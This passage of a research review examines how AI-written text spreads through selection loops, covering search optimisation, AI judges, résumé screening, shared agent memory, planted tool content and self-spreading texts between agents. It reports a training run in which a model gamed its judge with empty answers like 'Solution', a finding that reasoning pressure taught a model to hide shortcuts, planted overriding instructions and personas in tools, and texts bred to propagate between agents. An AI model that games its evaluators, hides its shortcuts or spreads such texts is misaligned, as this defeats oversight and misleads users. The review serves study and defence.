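Both researchers work for Graphite, the agency whose counts of AI-written articles appeared earlier. Graphite's *AI Search Collapse* presents the same simulations to a wider audience, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* notes that Graphite advises companies on becoming more visible in AI search, which gives the firm a commercial stake in the topic. Graphite has released its raw data, so others can check the results.

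A bigger limitation of the design is that nobody else publishes during the simulations, so no fresh text dilutes the model's articles. Fresh text can be enough to stop a pattern from spreading. Commercial search tools may also filter out near-duplicates. Druck and Smith say they have not proved that live AI search is collapsing.

### Publishers who want to be cited

The articles in those simulations were written only to restate an answer, but many real publishers want AI systems to cite them. Marketers use the term generative engine optimization (GEO) for editing pages to get these citations. According to Axios, companies post ranking lists that promote their own products or pay Reddit users to write about them.

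Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Last Choice*, describe GEO as a search problem. Take a question q, a page x and a possible edit r, and let J be the page's expected visibility in the model's answer. The publisher looks for

r* = arg max J(q, r(x)),

which means the edit that makes J as large as possible, among those that respect certain limits, such as keeping the facts intact. J does not measure whether the page has become more useful. Without a limit on truthfulness, an invented statistic that attracts citations is as good a solution as a real one. Wen and colleagues also list edits that add no information. One is to insert a second copy of a piece of evidence so that it stands out more.

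A publisher that edits its pages so that an AI search engine will cite them isn't an adversary, because it isn't trying to make the model fail. But by searching for edits that sway the model, it will find the model's weak spots as well as its reasonable preferences, and it may never learn which of the two a given edit relied on. Software can do this searching. *AgenticGEO* (Yuan, 2026) describes a system that evolves rewriting strategies, guided by a small model that predicts how the search engine would respond.

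*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of how well generative engine optimization (GEO) works. The best-known result comes from a 2024 experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues, who gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each question and edited one of them. Adding quotations raised that page's share of the answer, weighted by position, from 19.3% to 27.2%, while stuffing it with keywords lowered the share to 17.7%. The gain from quotations, a relative increase of about 40%, is the source of the common claim that GEO improves visibility by "up to 40%". It doesn't mean 40% more readers, and it applies to a page the model had already been given.

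The experiment did not strictly require added statistics and references to be true, so some of the gains may have come from false support, and rewarding that would be a weakness. Another study in the review points to a similar one. When pages disagreed, models tended to favour those that addressed the question most directly, often over those with signs of credibility such as scientific references. A publisher could exploit this by writing direct answers, which is also good writing practice.

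Most tricks do not work widely. In one benchmark that Martinez describes, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area gave a significant improvement, and gains shrank as more publishers adopted the same method. In another, which included the retrieval stage, rewriting the body of a page reduced its presence in the top 20 results by about 9% and its final citations by 6%. An edited page has to get past the retriever, any second-stage ranker and the answering model, whose faults only partly overlap. If an edit makes a page 25% less likely to be retrieved but 20% more likely to be cited once retrieved, its overall chance of being cited falls by 10% (0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9), and publishers who copy what gets cited will gradually abandon the edit.

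Publishers also get poor feedback because they can't see which pages the system retrieved and the answers keep changing. In one audit, only 18% of the pages cited by Google's AI Overviews were the same two months later, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. On one website that tried GEO, visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the pages it had left alone also rose 3.5-fold because ChatGPT was growing. An analysis that allowed for this growth estimated that the edits increased visits about 1.8-fold, and even that could have been chance. A publisher without such a comparison might credit the edits with the whole increase and repeat them everywhere. Edits that had no effect would then still spread, but only through drift.

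## AI judges that score AI-written work

A model trained against an AI judge gets immediate feedback on its writing, so an unintended search for the judge's weak spots should go much faster in training than on the web.

### A training run that collapsed

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports a search of this kind. Researchers were training a model to solve reasoning problems, and an open model called Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged whether each answer matched a reference answer. Answers judged to match earned a reward of 1, and the rest earned 0. Training then made the rewarded answers more likely.

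Early in the run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and stayed that short. The model was often writing only a stock phrase that introduces a solution, such as "Solution". The judge kept marking these answers correct, so training kept reinforcing them.

Later tests on the same judge help explain why real answers lost out. On MATH, a set of high-school problems, the judge accepted the bare word "Solution" 88.6% of the time. Suppose the judge marks real attempts accurately. A model that can solve 60% of the problems then gets an average reward of 0.6 for trying and 0.886 for writing only "Solution". The empty answer gets a higher average reward for any model that solves fewer than 88.6% of the problems, and the gap grows as the problems get harder.

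The model probably found this kind of answer easily, because worked solutions often begin with such a phrase. An answer that broke off early could contain little else, and a few rewards would be enough to start making such answers more common. The model ended up doing what an attacker would have done, although nobody was trying to fool the judge.

One run doesn't show how often this happens, and another run in the same paper did not collapse. This failure was easy to spot because the answers became so short. A judge that overrates confident wording could inflate the scores of full-length answers for much longer before anyone noticed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which might help developers trace such cases.

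### The same fault in other judges

The researchers then submitted ten empty answers, some just a single punctuation mark, to a range of judges on five sets of problems. The table shows how often each judge marked these answers correct. The last column gives the highest rate for any one answer on any one set.

| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (the judge in the failed run) | 66.8% | 90.9% |
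| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on those and 20,000 empty answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The rates behind these averages vary widely by subject. Claude 4 accepted 0.7% of the empty answers on a set of general questions but 28.2% on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A developer who tested it only on general questions would have had little reason to worry. GPT-4o did worse on easier mathematics, accepting 21.5% of the empty answers on grade-school arithmetic but only 3.6% on AIME.

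Larger judges did not reliably make fewer errors. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model accepted the fewest empty answers, but its verdicts on real answers barely agreed with GPT-4o's. The models with 7 to 14 billion parameters had a low error rate and agreed well with GPT-4o. Above that size, the error rate rose again.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI judges, describes a possible reason. Judges tend to solve the question themselves instead of evaluating the answer they were given, and larger models do this more. A judge whose own answer matches the reference may then approve the other model's answer without properly checking it.

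One of the experiments fits this account. When the researchers showed the judge only the answer and the reference, without the question, Qwen2.5-72B's error rate on grade-school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. On a set of open-ended questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so solving the question can't be the whole explanation. Judges often need to see open-ended questions anyway.

Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

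### Repairing the judge

To fix the fault, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 problems and kept only the first sentence of each solution. These sentences usually describe the planned solution without carrying out any of it. The researchers labelled them all as incorrect, added them to an existing set of 160,000 graded answers, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set.

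The last two rows of the table suggest that most of the improvement came from the original 160,000 examples. Training on those alone cut the average error rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The 20,000 additions removed most of the remaining errors, including those on the open-ended questions, where some phrases still had an error rate of about 11%. The additions did little harm to ordinary grading. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the repaired judge's agreement with human graders was 0.90, compared with 0.91 without the additions.

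Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that failed, produced the grades in the original set. The model trained on those grades did not pick up the fault, presumably because ordinary answers seldom trigger it. A faulty judge's grades can therefore be good training data, as long as the graded examples don't trigger the fault.

The researchers kept the ten test answers out of the 20,000, so the results show that the repair also worked on phrases it had not covered. But ten fixed answers are a mild test compared with a training run, which keeps producing new ones. The researchers suggest looking next at phrases that come late in a solution, such as those that announce a check of the work. The newest judge they tested, Claude 4, dates from 2025, and the error rates of current judges could be quite different.

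Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. During the run, the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the share stayed about the same, which suggests that the pressure taught the model not to mention its shortcuts.

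### Do AI judges prefer AI writing?

Outside training, a judge's verdict doesn't change a model's weights, but it can still determine which product somebody buys or which applicant gets an interview. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models making such choices prefer text written by models.

One study collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote competing versions. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced each seller's description to a list of features, and the models wrote from that list, so both versions contained roughly the same information. The models then acted as buyers or researchers and recommended one item from each pair. They saw every pair twice, with the order swapped.

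An AI judge that often chooses AI text is not necessarily at fault, because a good judge should choose the model's description if it is clearer than the seller's. Laurito and colleagues therefore asked 13 research assistants to choose between the same texts without knowing who had written them, and counted as bias only how much more often the models chose AI text than the people did.

| AI text compared with the human original | People chose the AI text | Models chose the AI text |
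|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, products | 36% | 89% |
| GPT-4, papers | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4, films | 58% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, products | 29% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5, papers | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5, films | 57% | 56% |

For papers, the models chose GPT-4's abstracts 78% of the time and people chose them 61% of the time. Much of the models' preference may therefore reflect better writing, and the remaining 17 points are the measured bias. For products, people preferred the sellers' descriptions and the models preferred GPT-4's, a gap of 53 points.

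The human panel had only six people for each kind of text. With a different panel, the gap on products would probably still have been wide, but the 12-point gap on films could easily depend on who did the rating. The film comparison may also reflect differences in content as well as style, because the models wrote their plot summaries from memory, given only a title and a year.

Using human preference as the standard is open to dispute, because AI text may simply be more effective. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answer that "effective" has no clear meaning unless somebody specifies the audience. AI text may well be more effective at persuading AI systems, but that is the effect they set out to measure, and it disadvantages people who write their own text. Their answer seems right when a model chooses on a person's behalf. A shopper gains nothing when an AI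 assistant picks a product for its better description if the shopper would have found that description worse.

Human taste is a weaker standard when a question has a checkable answer, because people can prefer a wrong answer. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites a study of such questions by Chen, Wei and others, which found that strong AI judges' preference for their own answers was mostly justified, because those answers were right.

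### A shared taste or a taste for one's own text

Laurito and colleagues used the same five models as writers and as judges, so their data can also show whether each model favors its own text in particular. This matters for selection because the effects of several judges can cancel out only if the judges have different preferences.

Żatuchin rebuilt the results from the 21,828 valid choices in the public data and fitted the model

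yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ·[i = j] + error,

where yᵢⱼ is how often judge j chose writer i's text over the human one. The term aᵢ captures how appealing that writer's text is to all the judges, and bⱼ captures how much that judge likes AI text in general. The bracket equals 1 when writer and judge are the same model and 0 otherwise, so γ is the extra preference for one's own text. With five writers and five judges, γ works out as the average of the five own-text cells minus the average of the other twenty.

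Judges chose product descriptions written by their own model an average of 78.8% of the time, and those written by other models 77.5% of the time. The difference was slightly negative for papers and 5.4 points for films. Across all three categories, the difference, γ, was 1.9 percentage points. Żatuchin reassigned the judges' labels in all 120 possible ways to test whether chance could produce that result, and 17 of the assignments gave a difference at least as large. A 5-point preference for a judge's own text would very probably have shown up in the data, but a preference of 2 or 3 points remains possible. The preference the judges shared was far larger, with every judge choosing GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time.

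The order of the texts also strongly influenced the judges. In the runs that recorded it, the typical judge decided about 40% of items by position, choosing the first text (or, for some judges, the second) regardless of content. Showing each pair in both orders keeps this bias from favoring AI or human text, but it pulls the measured preference toward 50%. Suppose a judge picks the first text regardless of content in 80% of cases and picks the AI text in 90% of the rest. Its measured preference for AI text would be only 58%. The published figures may therefore understate the true preference for AI text.

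Żatuchin re-analyzed old data, so he confirmed the calculations but did not replicate the experiment. The analysis covers five models, all released by 2024. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and acknowledges that the question bears on its business.

More recent studies of self-preference, which Żatuchin reviews, give mixed results. Yang and colleagues tested 20 judges in 2026 on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favored their own text and nine favored the other text. Guey and Bougault, who used a program to check which answers were valid, found no self-preference in four model families, although they could have missed an effect of up to 13 points. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favored other models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. These studies mostly compare one model's text with another's, so they don't establish whether current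 judges still prefer AI text to human text.

Research on AI search also suggests that different models share tastes. Wu and colleagues, also cited by Żatuchin, derived rules for what web content Gemini, GPT and Claude prefer, and found that 79% to 84% of the rules were the same across the three. Using many different AI judges may therefore give a society less protection than it expects.

### Résumés that models write and models screen

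Hiring is an obvious place for such a preference to matter, because applicants and employers now often use the same few models. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025, revised June 2026), Xu, Li and Jiang started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots became common. They removed the opening summary from each résumé and had a model write a new one from the rest. The same model then compared the two summaries, without the rest of the résumé, and picked the one it judged stronger.

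The paper measures the gap between the chance that a model picks its own summary and the chance that it picks the other. After controls for quality, the gap for GPT-4o was 82%, which means it chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. With the same controls, the gap was between 67% and 82% for the five larger models, but much lower for the small ones, at 28% for Mistral-7B and about 12% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

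Xu and colleagues used a statistical model to compare the two summaries in each pair, controlling for length, tone, types of words and similarity to the rest of the résumé. None of these features directly measures how well a summary presents a candidate, so some difference in quality could remain. They therefore also recruited 18 people, who each compared 30 pairs without knowing who wrote them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B tended to choose their own summaries even where people had judged the human version better. This result is stronger evidence of bias than the statistical model provides, although only three people rated each combination. Laurito and colleagues used the same test.

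Many applicants ask a chatbot to polish a summary they have already written. In a second version of the experiment, the models only polished existing summaries, and most still preferred their own revisions to the originals, though generally by a smaller margin than in the first version.

"Self-preference" may be a misleading name for this result, because a model that favors all AI text equally would also choose its own summary over a human one. Direct comparisons between models suggest that their preferences are mostly shared. With the same controls, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12% and over Llama's by 15.5%, but GPT-4o favored DeepSeek's over its own, and Llama had little preference either way. When human ratings were the measure of quality, none of these preferences was statistically significant. The claim in the paper's abstract that models consistently prefer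 their own résumés to those of other models is therefore stronger than the results support. An applicant probably gets most of the benefit from any capable chatbot, without having to guess which one the employer uses.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool contained five candidates, and each candidate appeared twice, once with the human-written summary and once with one written by the screening model. The model picked four of the ten résumés. Without bias, an average of two of the four would have AI-written summaries. Résumés with the model's own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with human-written summaries, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

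These figures probably overstate the effect in practice. In the simulation, each AI-written résumé competes with one that lists the same jobs and skills, so the two differ only in style. Real applicants also differ in experience, so style matters less. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the summary reduced GPT-4o's gap from 82% to 61% and Llama's from 79% to 30%. Taking a majority vote among the screening model and two small models that had shown little bias reduced the gaps to between 23% and 30%. But replacing the two small models with coin tosses would also halve any gap, because both tosses would go against the screening model a quarter of the time. A smaller gap therefore doesn't prove that the choices are better, and an employer would also want to know whether the three models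 together still recognize the stronger candidates.

### How applicants could train the screeners' weak spots into résumés

This becomes a loop only if the screening model's choices affect what later applicants write. That could easily happen, because people reuse résumés that got them interviews, share them with friends, and copy examples that career websites present as successful.

The simulated advantage gives a rough idea of how fast AI-written résumés could spread. Suppose that a tenth of applicants submit them, and that in each hiring round people copy the style of those who made the last shortlist. If an AI-written résumé is always 60% more likely to get through, the ratio of AI-written to human-written résumés grows by a factor of 1.6 per round, and the AI share reaches 54% after five rounds. With an advantage of 23%, the share reaches 24% in the same time.

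That process would spread AI writing in general, which many applicants use for other reasons. Selection can also favor particular wordings. Chatbots can word the same résumé summary in many ways, so applicants send out slightly different versions. If the screening model overrates a certain phrase, résumés containing it will lead to interviews more often, and the phrase will spread as people copy those résumés.

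A single applicant could hardly detect this. If a wording raises the chance of an interview from 5% to 8%, an applicant would need to send about a thousand applications with each version to detect the difference reliably. But the phrase can spread without anybody knowing it works, just as training produced the empty answers without any understanding of the judge. A résumé-writing service with thousands of clients could detect the difference and would have a commercial reason to use the phrase, though its staff might believe they had learned to write better résumés.

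Several things work against the loop. Employers replace their screening models, and a new model may not share the old one's faults. Applicants have different careers to describe, which brings in fresh text. A phrase that gets someone an interview doesn't help in the interview, so people who copy only from applicants who were hired would be copying partly from candidates with real strengths. It would also help if employers used different models, but less so if those models gave high scores to the same kinds of writing.

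Xu and colleagues suggest that repeated hiring could lock in the dominant model's style. They did not measure this, because their simulation covers a single round and its résumés never change in response to the outcome. No published study appears to have tracked how the wording of applications changes over successive rounds of AI screening. A steady increase in chatbot style would not demonstrate selection, since it would also occur if more people used chatbots. An employer that switched screening models could supply better evidence with the swap test described earlier, by checking whether the phrases the old model overrated become rarer among new applicants after the switch.

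## Agents that reuse each other's notes and messages

A résumé phrase spreads only if applicants copy it, but in an agent that keeps notes, software does the copying. The agent writes a record of each task to shared state, a store it also reads when it works for other people. For each new request, it retrieves the best-matching records, acts on them along with the request, and saves the result as another record. A note that was right for one person can therefore change the answers other people get.

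### One user's definition, another user's error

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a hospital database. A user asks an agent to count last year's patients. The agent takes "last year" to mean the calendar year and correctly answers 0. Another user asks the same question but adds that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent correctly answers 2 and stores the exchange, without recording that the definition applied only to that request. When a third user asks the original question without defining "last year", the agent applies the stored definition and wrongly answers 2.

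To measure such errors, the researchers ran each later task twice, with and without the earlier user's exchange in the store. The contamination rate is the share of runs in which adding the exchange changed the outcome. They tested three kinds of convention. Some changed the meaning of a term, as with "last year". Some changed how the agent processed a result, such as by rounding costs to the nearest dollar. Others changed the procedure, such as by counting each patient once when the question called for every occurrence.

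The agent ran on GPT-4o in every test. To answer questions about two hospital databases, MIMIC-III and eICU, it wrote code and stored each question with its code. In a simulated Slack workspace, it could see everyone's past conversations. The table shows contamination rates before and after the researchers added a step that cleans each record before storage.

| Setting | Meaning | Processing | Procedure | Overall |
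|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59% → 28% | 69% → 47% | 44% → 41% | 60% → 41% |
| eICU | 89% → 63% | 67% → 7% | 64% → 50% | 71% → 33% |
| Slack | 83% → 0% | 20% → 7% | 67% → 7% | 57% → 6% |

The initial rates of 57% to 71% come from tests designed to produce errors, so they don't show that shared notes would spoil most answers in ordinary use. The researchers wrote 34 conventions by hand so that each would cause an error if the agent reused it. They paired each one with up to three closely related tasks, and kept only tasks that the agent got right without the convention. In the hospital tests, the store held five records and the agent retrieved four of them, so even a random choice would have included the misleading record 80% of the time. Most questions in a real hospital would match no odd convention. If one question in 200 did, and 60% of those went wrong, the overall error rate would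 rise by 0.3 percentage points.

Some of the Slack errors are also debatable. In one test, a user said that one channel was only for official announcements. Another user later asked the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members. That was the announcements channel, and the agent posted the survey elsewhere. The study counts this as contamination, but a human assistant might well have done the same.

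The hospital errors are clearer, but many would be hard to notice. In eICU, 98% of the failures were wrong answers that looked normal. In MIMIC-III, which has a more complicated structure, 41% of the failures produced no answer, often because the reused code broke.

### Why cleaning works better on chat than on code

In the cleaning step, GPT-4o rewrote each record before storage. It kept the basic task and the facts, and removed personal preferences, local definitions and formatting requests. If it couldn't safely separate the two, it stored nothing.

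Cleaning nearly eliminated contamination in Slack, where the records contained only conversation. Once the cleaner removed the sentence that stated a convention, little remained for the agent to reuse. Hospital records also contained code, which the cleaner mostly left unchanged. In one case, a user asked how much a patient's breathing rate had changed and wanted the answer without a plus or minus sign. The agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest, although the question called for the last reading minus the first. The cleaner deleted the request to omit the sign but kept the code. A later user who asked the same question without that request got 26 instead of the correct answer, −1.

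Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to how much old code the agent reuses. A rounding rule is often a single instruction, which the agent can leave out when it writes its own code. It seems to have done so in eICU, where cleaning cut processing errors from 67% to 7%. In MIMIC-III, where more than half of the queries combine three or more tables, the agent copied old code more often, and processing errors fell only from 69% to 47%. Cleaning helped least with procedures, which shape the whole program and so aren't contained in any single line.

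They suggest that agents write fresh code from the cleaned request, recheck old records before using them for someone else, and label each record with its origin. Labels alone may not be enough, since agents in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* misused other people's preferences even though the prompt said whose they were. Good behavior in one kind of work also doesn't guarantee it in another. Gemma had the highest misuse rate in coding, where agents adopted another user's naming rules, while Gemini and DeepSeek had the highest rates in tasks such as ordering and booking.

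Summaries could make cleaning harder because a cleaner that looks for the original wording could miss contaminated material that a summary has transformed. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* calls it "memory laundering" when an agent later reuses the transformed material. *Always-On Agents* proposes a stricter rule that writing something to shared memory may keep or narrow its scope but never silently widen it. The "last year" record breaks that rule because a definition meant for one request came to apply to everyone's requests.

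These experiments show misplaced reuse, not selection. The researchers reset the hospital agent's memory between trials, so errors could not build up. In a running system, the agent might store the third user's wrong answer too, this time under the plain question. Suppose a store contains one right record and one wrong one, and that for each new question the agent copies a random record and stores the result. On average, half the records will still be wrong, but the wrong share in any one store is equally likely to settle at any value between almost none and almost all. This is drift, because wrong records are no more likely to be copied than right ones.

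Selection could begin if the operators deleted every record that users complained about. Users would report missing answers and absurd totals but miss plausible wrong counts, which the agent would keep copying. The store would gradually fill with the errors that are hardest to notice, although everyone involved was trying to improve it. Yang and colleagues did not test this scenario.

An agent's notes on a single user can also reinforce themselves. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that repeat or presuppose a stored detail about a user, prompting the user to reply in ways that strengthen the stored profile. For example, an assistant that has noted that a user is a beginner may give only simple explanations. The user's simple follow-up questions then seem to confirm the note. This comes closer to selection, because the agent's use of the note produces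 support for it, whether or not it is true.

### Planted content and the role of names

Agents can also share tools, which they call by name. If one agent sets up a date-formatting tool that puts the year first, and another calls a tool of the same name expecting the month first, the second agent gets dates in the wrong format, but an ordinary log records only a successful call. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) uses this example to introduce unwanted behavior that persists through names and automatic triggers.

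Wang planted the unwanted content deliberately, so the results don't show how often ordinary use would create it. Ten scenarios covered false facts, preferences, overriding instructions and a change of persona. Wang added text to the model's instructions, registered altered tools under legitimate names, or set up response rules triggered by certain keywords. Across 20 models, the share of outputs that reflected the planted content ranged from 20% to 100%, with a median of 70%. Larger models were not reliably more resistant.

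How long the content lasted depended on its type. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a planted preference or instruction still affected all ten runs after ten turns of conversation, while the number of runs showing a persona's sign-off fell from nine to one. The model never accepted the false claim that Lyon is the capital of France, but two Qwen coding models kept repeating planted false facts. Wang's explanation is that a model can check a claim about France against its existing knowledge, but has no such basis for rejecting an instruction to always recommend Python. However, if the planted text was still in the model's input, an assistant should still be following it after ten turns.

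Wang switched three mechanisms on and off: names, automatic triggers and spread between contexts. With names off, contamination was zero in every combination. With only names on, it was 95% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 45% for Llama-3.1-8B, and the other two mechanisms made little difference. Wang notes that the zero is partly due to the design, because switching off names also removed the content's way in. The test shows that names are enough to carry contamination in this system, but not that they are the main cause elsewhere.

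In a line of four agents, contamination rose from 40% to 75%. Selection isn't needed to explain this, since the same rise would occur if about a quarter of the runs that were still clean picked up the content at each of the three handovers. An older abstract of *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports a threefold increase and personas that did not fade, but the final paper revises both findings. The final paper also reports that a separate model call, which did not see the contaminated conversation, reduced contamination by 20% to 79%, with a median of 36.5%.

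### What repeated retelling does to a text

Agents usually reword the messages they pass along. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied this in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, using chains of 50 steps. At each step, a model had to rephrase, take inspiration from or continue the previous text. They ran five chains for each combination of six models, three tasks and 20 starting texts, for a total of 1,800.

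Texts that started out very different often became more alike. The researchers call the point toward which they moved an attractor, and estimated it by fitting a straight line:

final value = I + s × starting value.

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves the value toward an attractor at I/(1 − s), and the strength of the pull is 1 − s. Suppose the value is a text's length in characters, with I = 300 and s = 0.4. The attractor is then 500 characters, and a text of 1,000 characters shrinks to 700 after one chain and to 580 after a second.

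Rude or disrespectful language disappeared quickly. Length had a weaker attractor, and its direction depended on the model. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them. The attraction was weakest when models only had to rephrase a text and strongest when they continued one. The result of a single step did not always predict the result of a long chain. In one task, a Mistral model's text was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at first, but after nine steps the Llama texts were much less toxic.

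Each text in these chains has exactly one successor, so no text is selected over another. But each model shifts the wording in its own direction, so the changes aren't purely random and could still move a text toward a weak spot. Many AI judges, for example, prefer AI-written text, so several rounds of rewriting might raise a text's score with such a judge even though nobody compared versions.

An earlier experiment, *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), passed a story along a chain of 50 agents. The word "magic" survived almost to the end, while "learn" vanished after a few retellings. This one chain can't show whether "magic" had an advantage or survived by chance. Finding out would require many chains that start with the same words and in which versions compete for a limited number of places.

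### Text bred to be copied

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) deliberately made texts compete to spread between agents. They were looking for text that leads an agent both to adopt an idea and to pass it on. One model wrote many variants, the researchers tested how well each spread, and the best became the starting point for more variants. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the dominance of AI over humans.

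In one setting, pairs of agents met briefly and then lost their conversation history, so an idea could survive only in files the agents had saved. As with curated text, a growth factor determines whether the idea spreads. If each agent carrying the idea passes it on in a fraction p of its meetings, the idea spreads when each carrier meets more than 1/p other agents. Carriers that had saved the text among their standing instructions had a p of about 0.55, so two meetings each are enough. Carriers that had saved it in another file passed it on only 17% of the time. When they didn't pass it on, it was usually because they never brought it up.

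Retelling often diluted the message, as in the telephone experiments. In some chains the original idea faded while the text kept spreading just as well. One text about AI welfare lost its position on rights but kept its request to recognize and remember the next agent. That request got the text copied, so selection for copying should preserve it even as the idea the researchers cared about disappears. The experiment's design contributed to this result, because an agent continued the chain only if its files contained something likely to spread, whether or not the original idea was still there.

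When the researchers also selected for texts that kept their message, the successful texts tended to include requests for exact copying. Exact copying would also preserve any feature that exploits a weak spot. This does not show that such text would arise by itself, since the researchers chose the goal and did the selecting.

The bred texts also often failed to spread. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every text that asked for an action, although GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and agents with other work to do often didn't pass the text on. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune, even when the researchers bred new texts to overcome it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the agent carrying the text to remove it from its files. Such a warning gives developers a simple defense,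 at least against the texts and models in this study.

### Moltbook

People could tell their agents what to post on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, so it is hard to tell which posts show how agents influence each other outside the laboratory. Posts about machine consciousness, a religion based on crustaceans and hostility toward humans made international news as signs of a culture that agents had developed among themselves. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites investigations which found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that a security flaw let people post as any of them.

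Li tried to separate the two kinds of activity by timing. The site's agents ran on software that wakes them at regular intervals of at least four hours to browse and perhaps post, but a person can make an agent post at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the time between posts by the average. Li classed accounts with a result below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

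Li then took six themes that had drawn wide attention and traced each to the first account that posted about it. None began with a clearly autonomous account. The posts about consciousness, the religion and cryptocurrency started with irregular accounts. Hostility toward humans started with an account whose type was unclear. Its share of posts fell to about a seventh of the earlier level after a 44-hour shutdown forced operators to reconnect their agents. The phrase "my human" appeared in the site's own instructions. The origin of claims about a secret language remained uncertain.

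The timing test is weaker than these results suggest. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts at random half the time would score about 0.71, which counts as unclear even if nobody steers it. An agent that posted every four hours for five days, except during the shutdown, would score about 1.3 and count as human-influenced, unless the calculation excluded that gap. Li treats the restart as confirmation because 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. But Li also reports that the autonomous share rose over the following days and attributes this to autonomous agents returning before people did, which contradicts the first explanation. The exact split between people and agents is therefore uncertain, although there is little doubt that people were heavily involved.

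Copying on the site doesn't show that agents chose to repeat each other. Li cites a finding that about a third of messages duplicated common templates. One group of 118 identical posts, which offered to trade upvotes, came entirely from accounts that posted at very irregular intervals. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in part of Li's data, almost all on one day. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a script.

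Agents had little back-and-forth with each other. In Li's data, 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and agents returned each other's comments only about 1% of the time. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the site may have been largely a thin imitation of human online behavior. Popular posts also had little advantage in reaching new readers, since 85.9% of first contacts between agents came through new posts with fewer than ten upvotes.

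That leaves little room for selection, which requires readers' responses to affect what survives and gets copied. For example, *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) found that negative posts drew many more replies than others did. But the replies were mostly neutral, and there was little sign that the negative mood spread from one day to the next, so the extra attention did not seem to lead to copying.

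The evidence conflicts on whether agents learned from upvotes. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents adapted little to feedback and did not converge with the agents they interacted with. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites evidence that agents drifted from their assigned roles and shifted toward the kind of content that earned upvotes. Such a shift would be a form of selection, but agents would be selecting each other's text only if the votes came from agents rather than from people or scripts.

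Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for self-spreading text on Moltbook and found several attempts, but no evidence that any had been very successful. In their simulated version of the site, breeding texts also failed to produce one that spread through posts alone. Agents trusted public posts less than direct messages, unrelated posts diluted the text, and reposts became too vague to spread further. Moltbook had variation and plenty of repetition, but so far there is no good example of a text that spread there because agents were prone to copy it.

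### Chatbot characters that users repost

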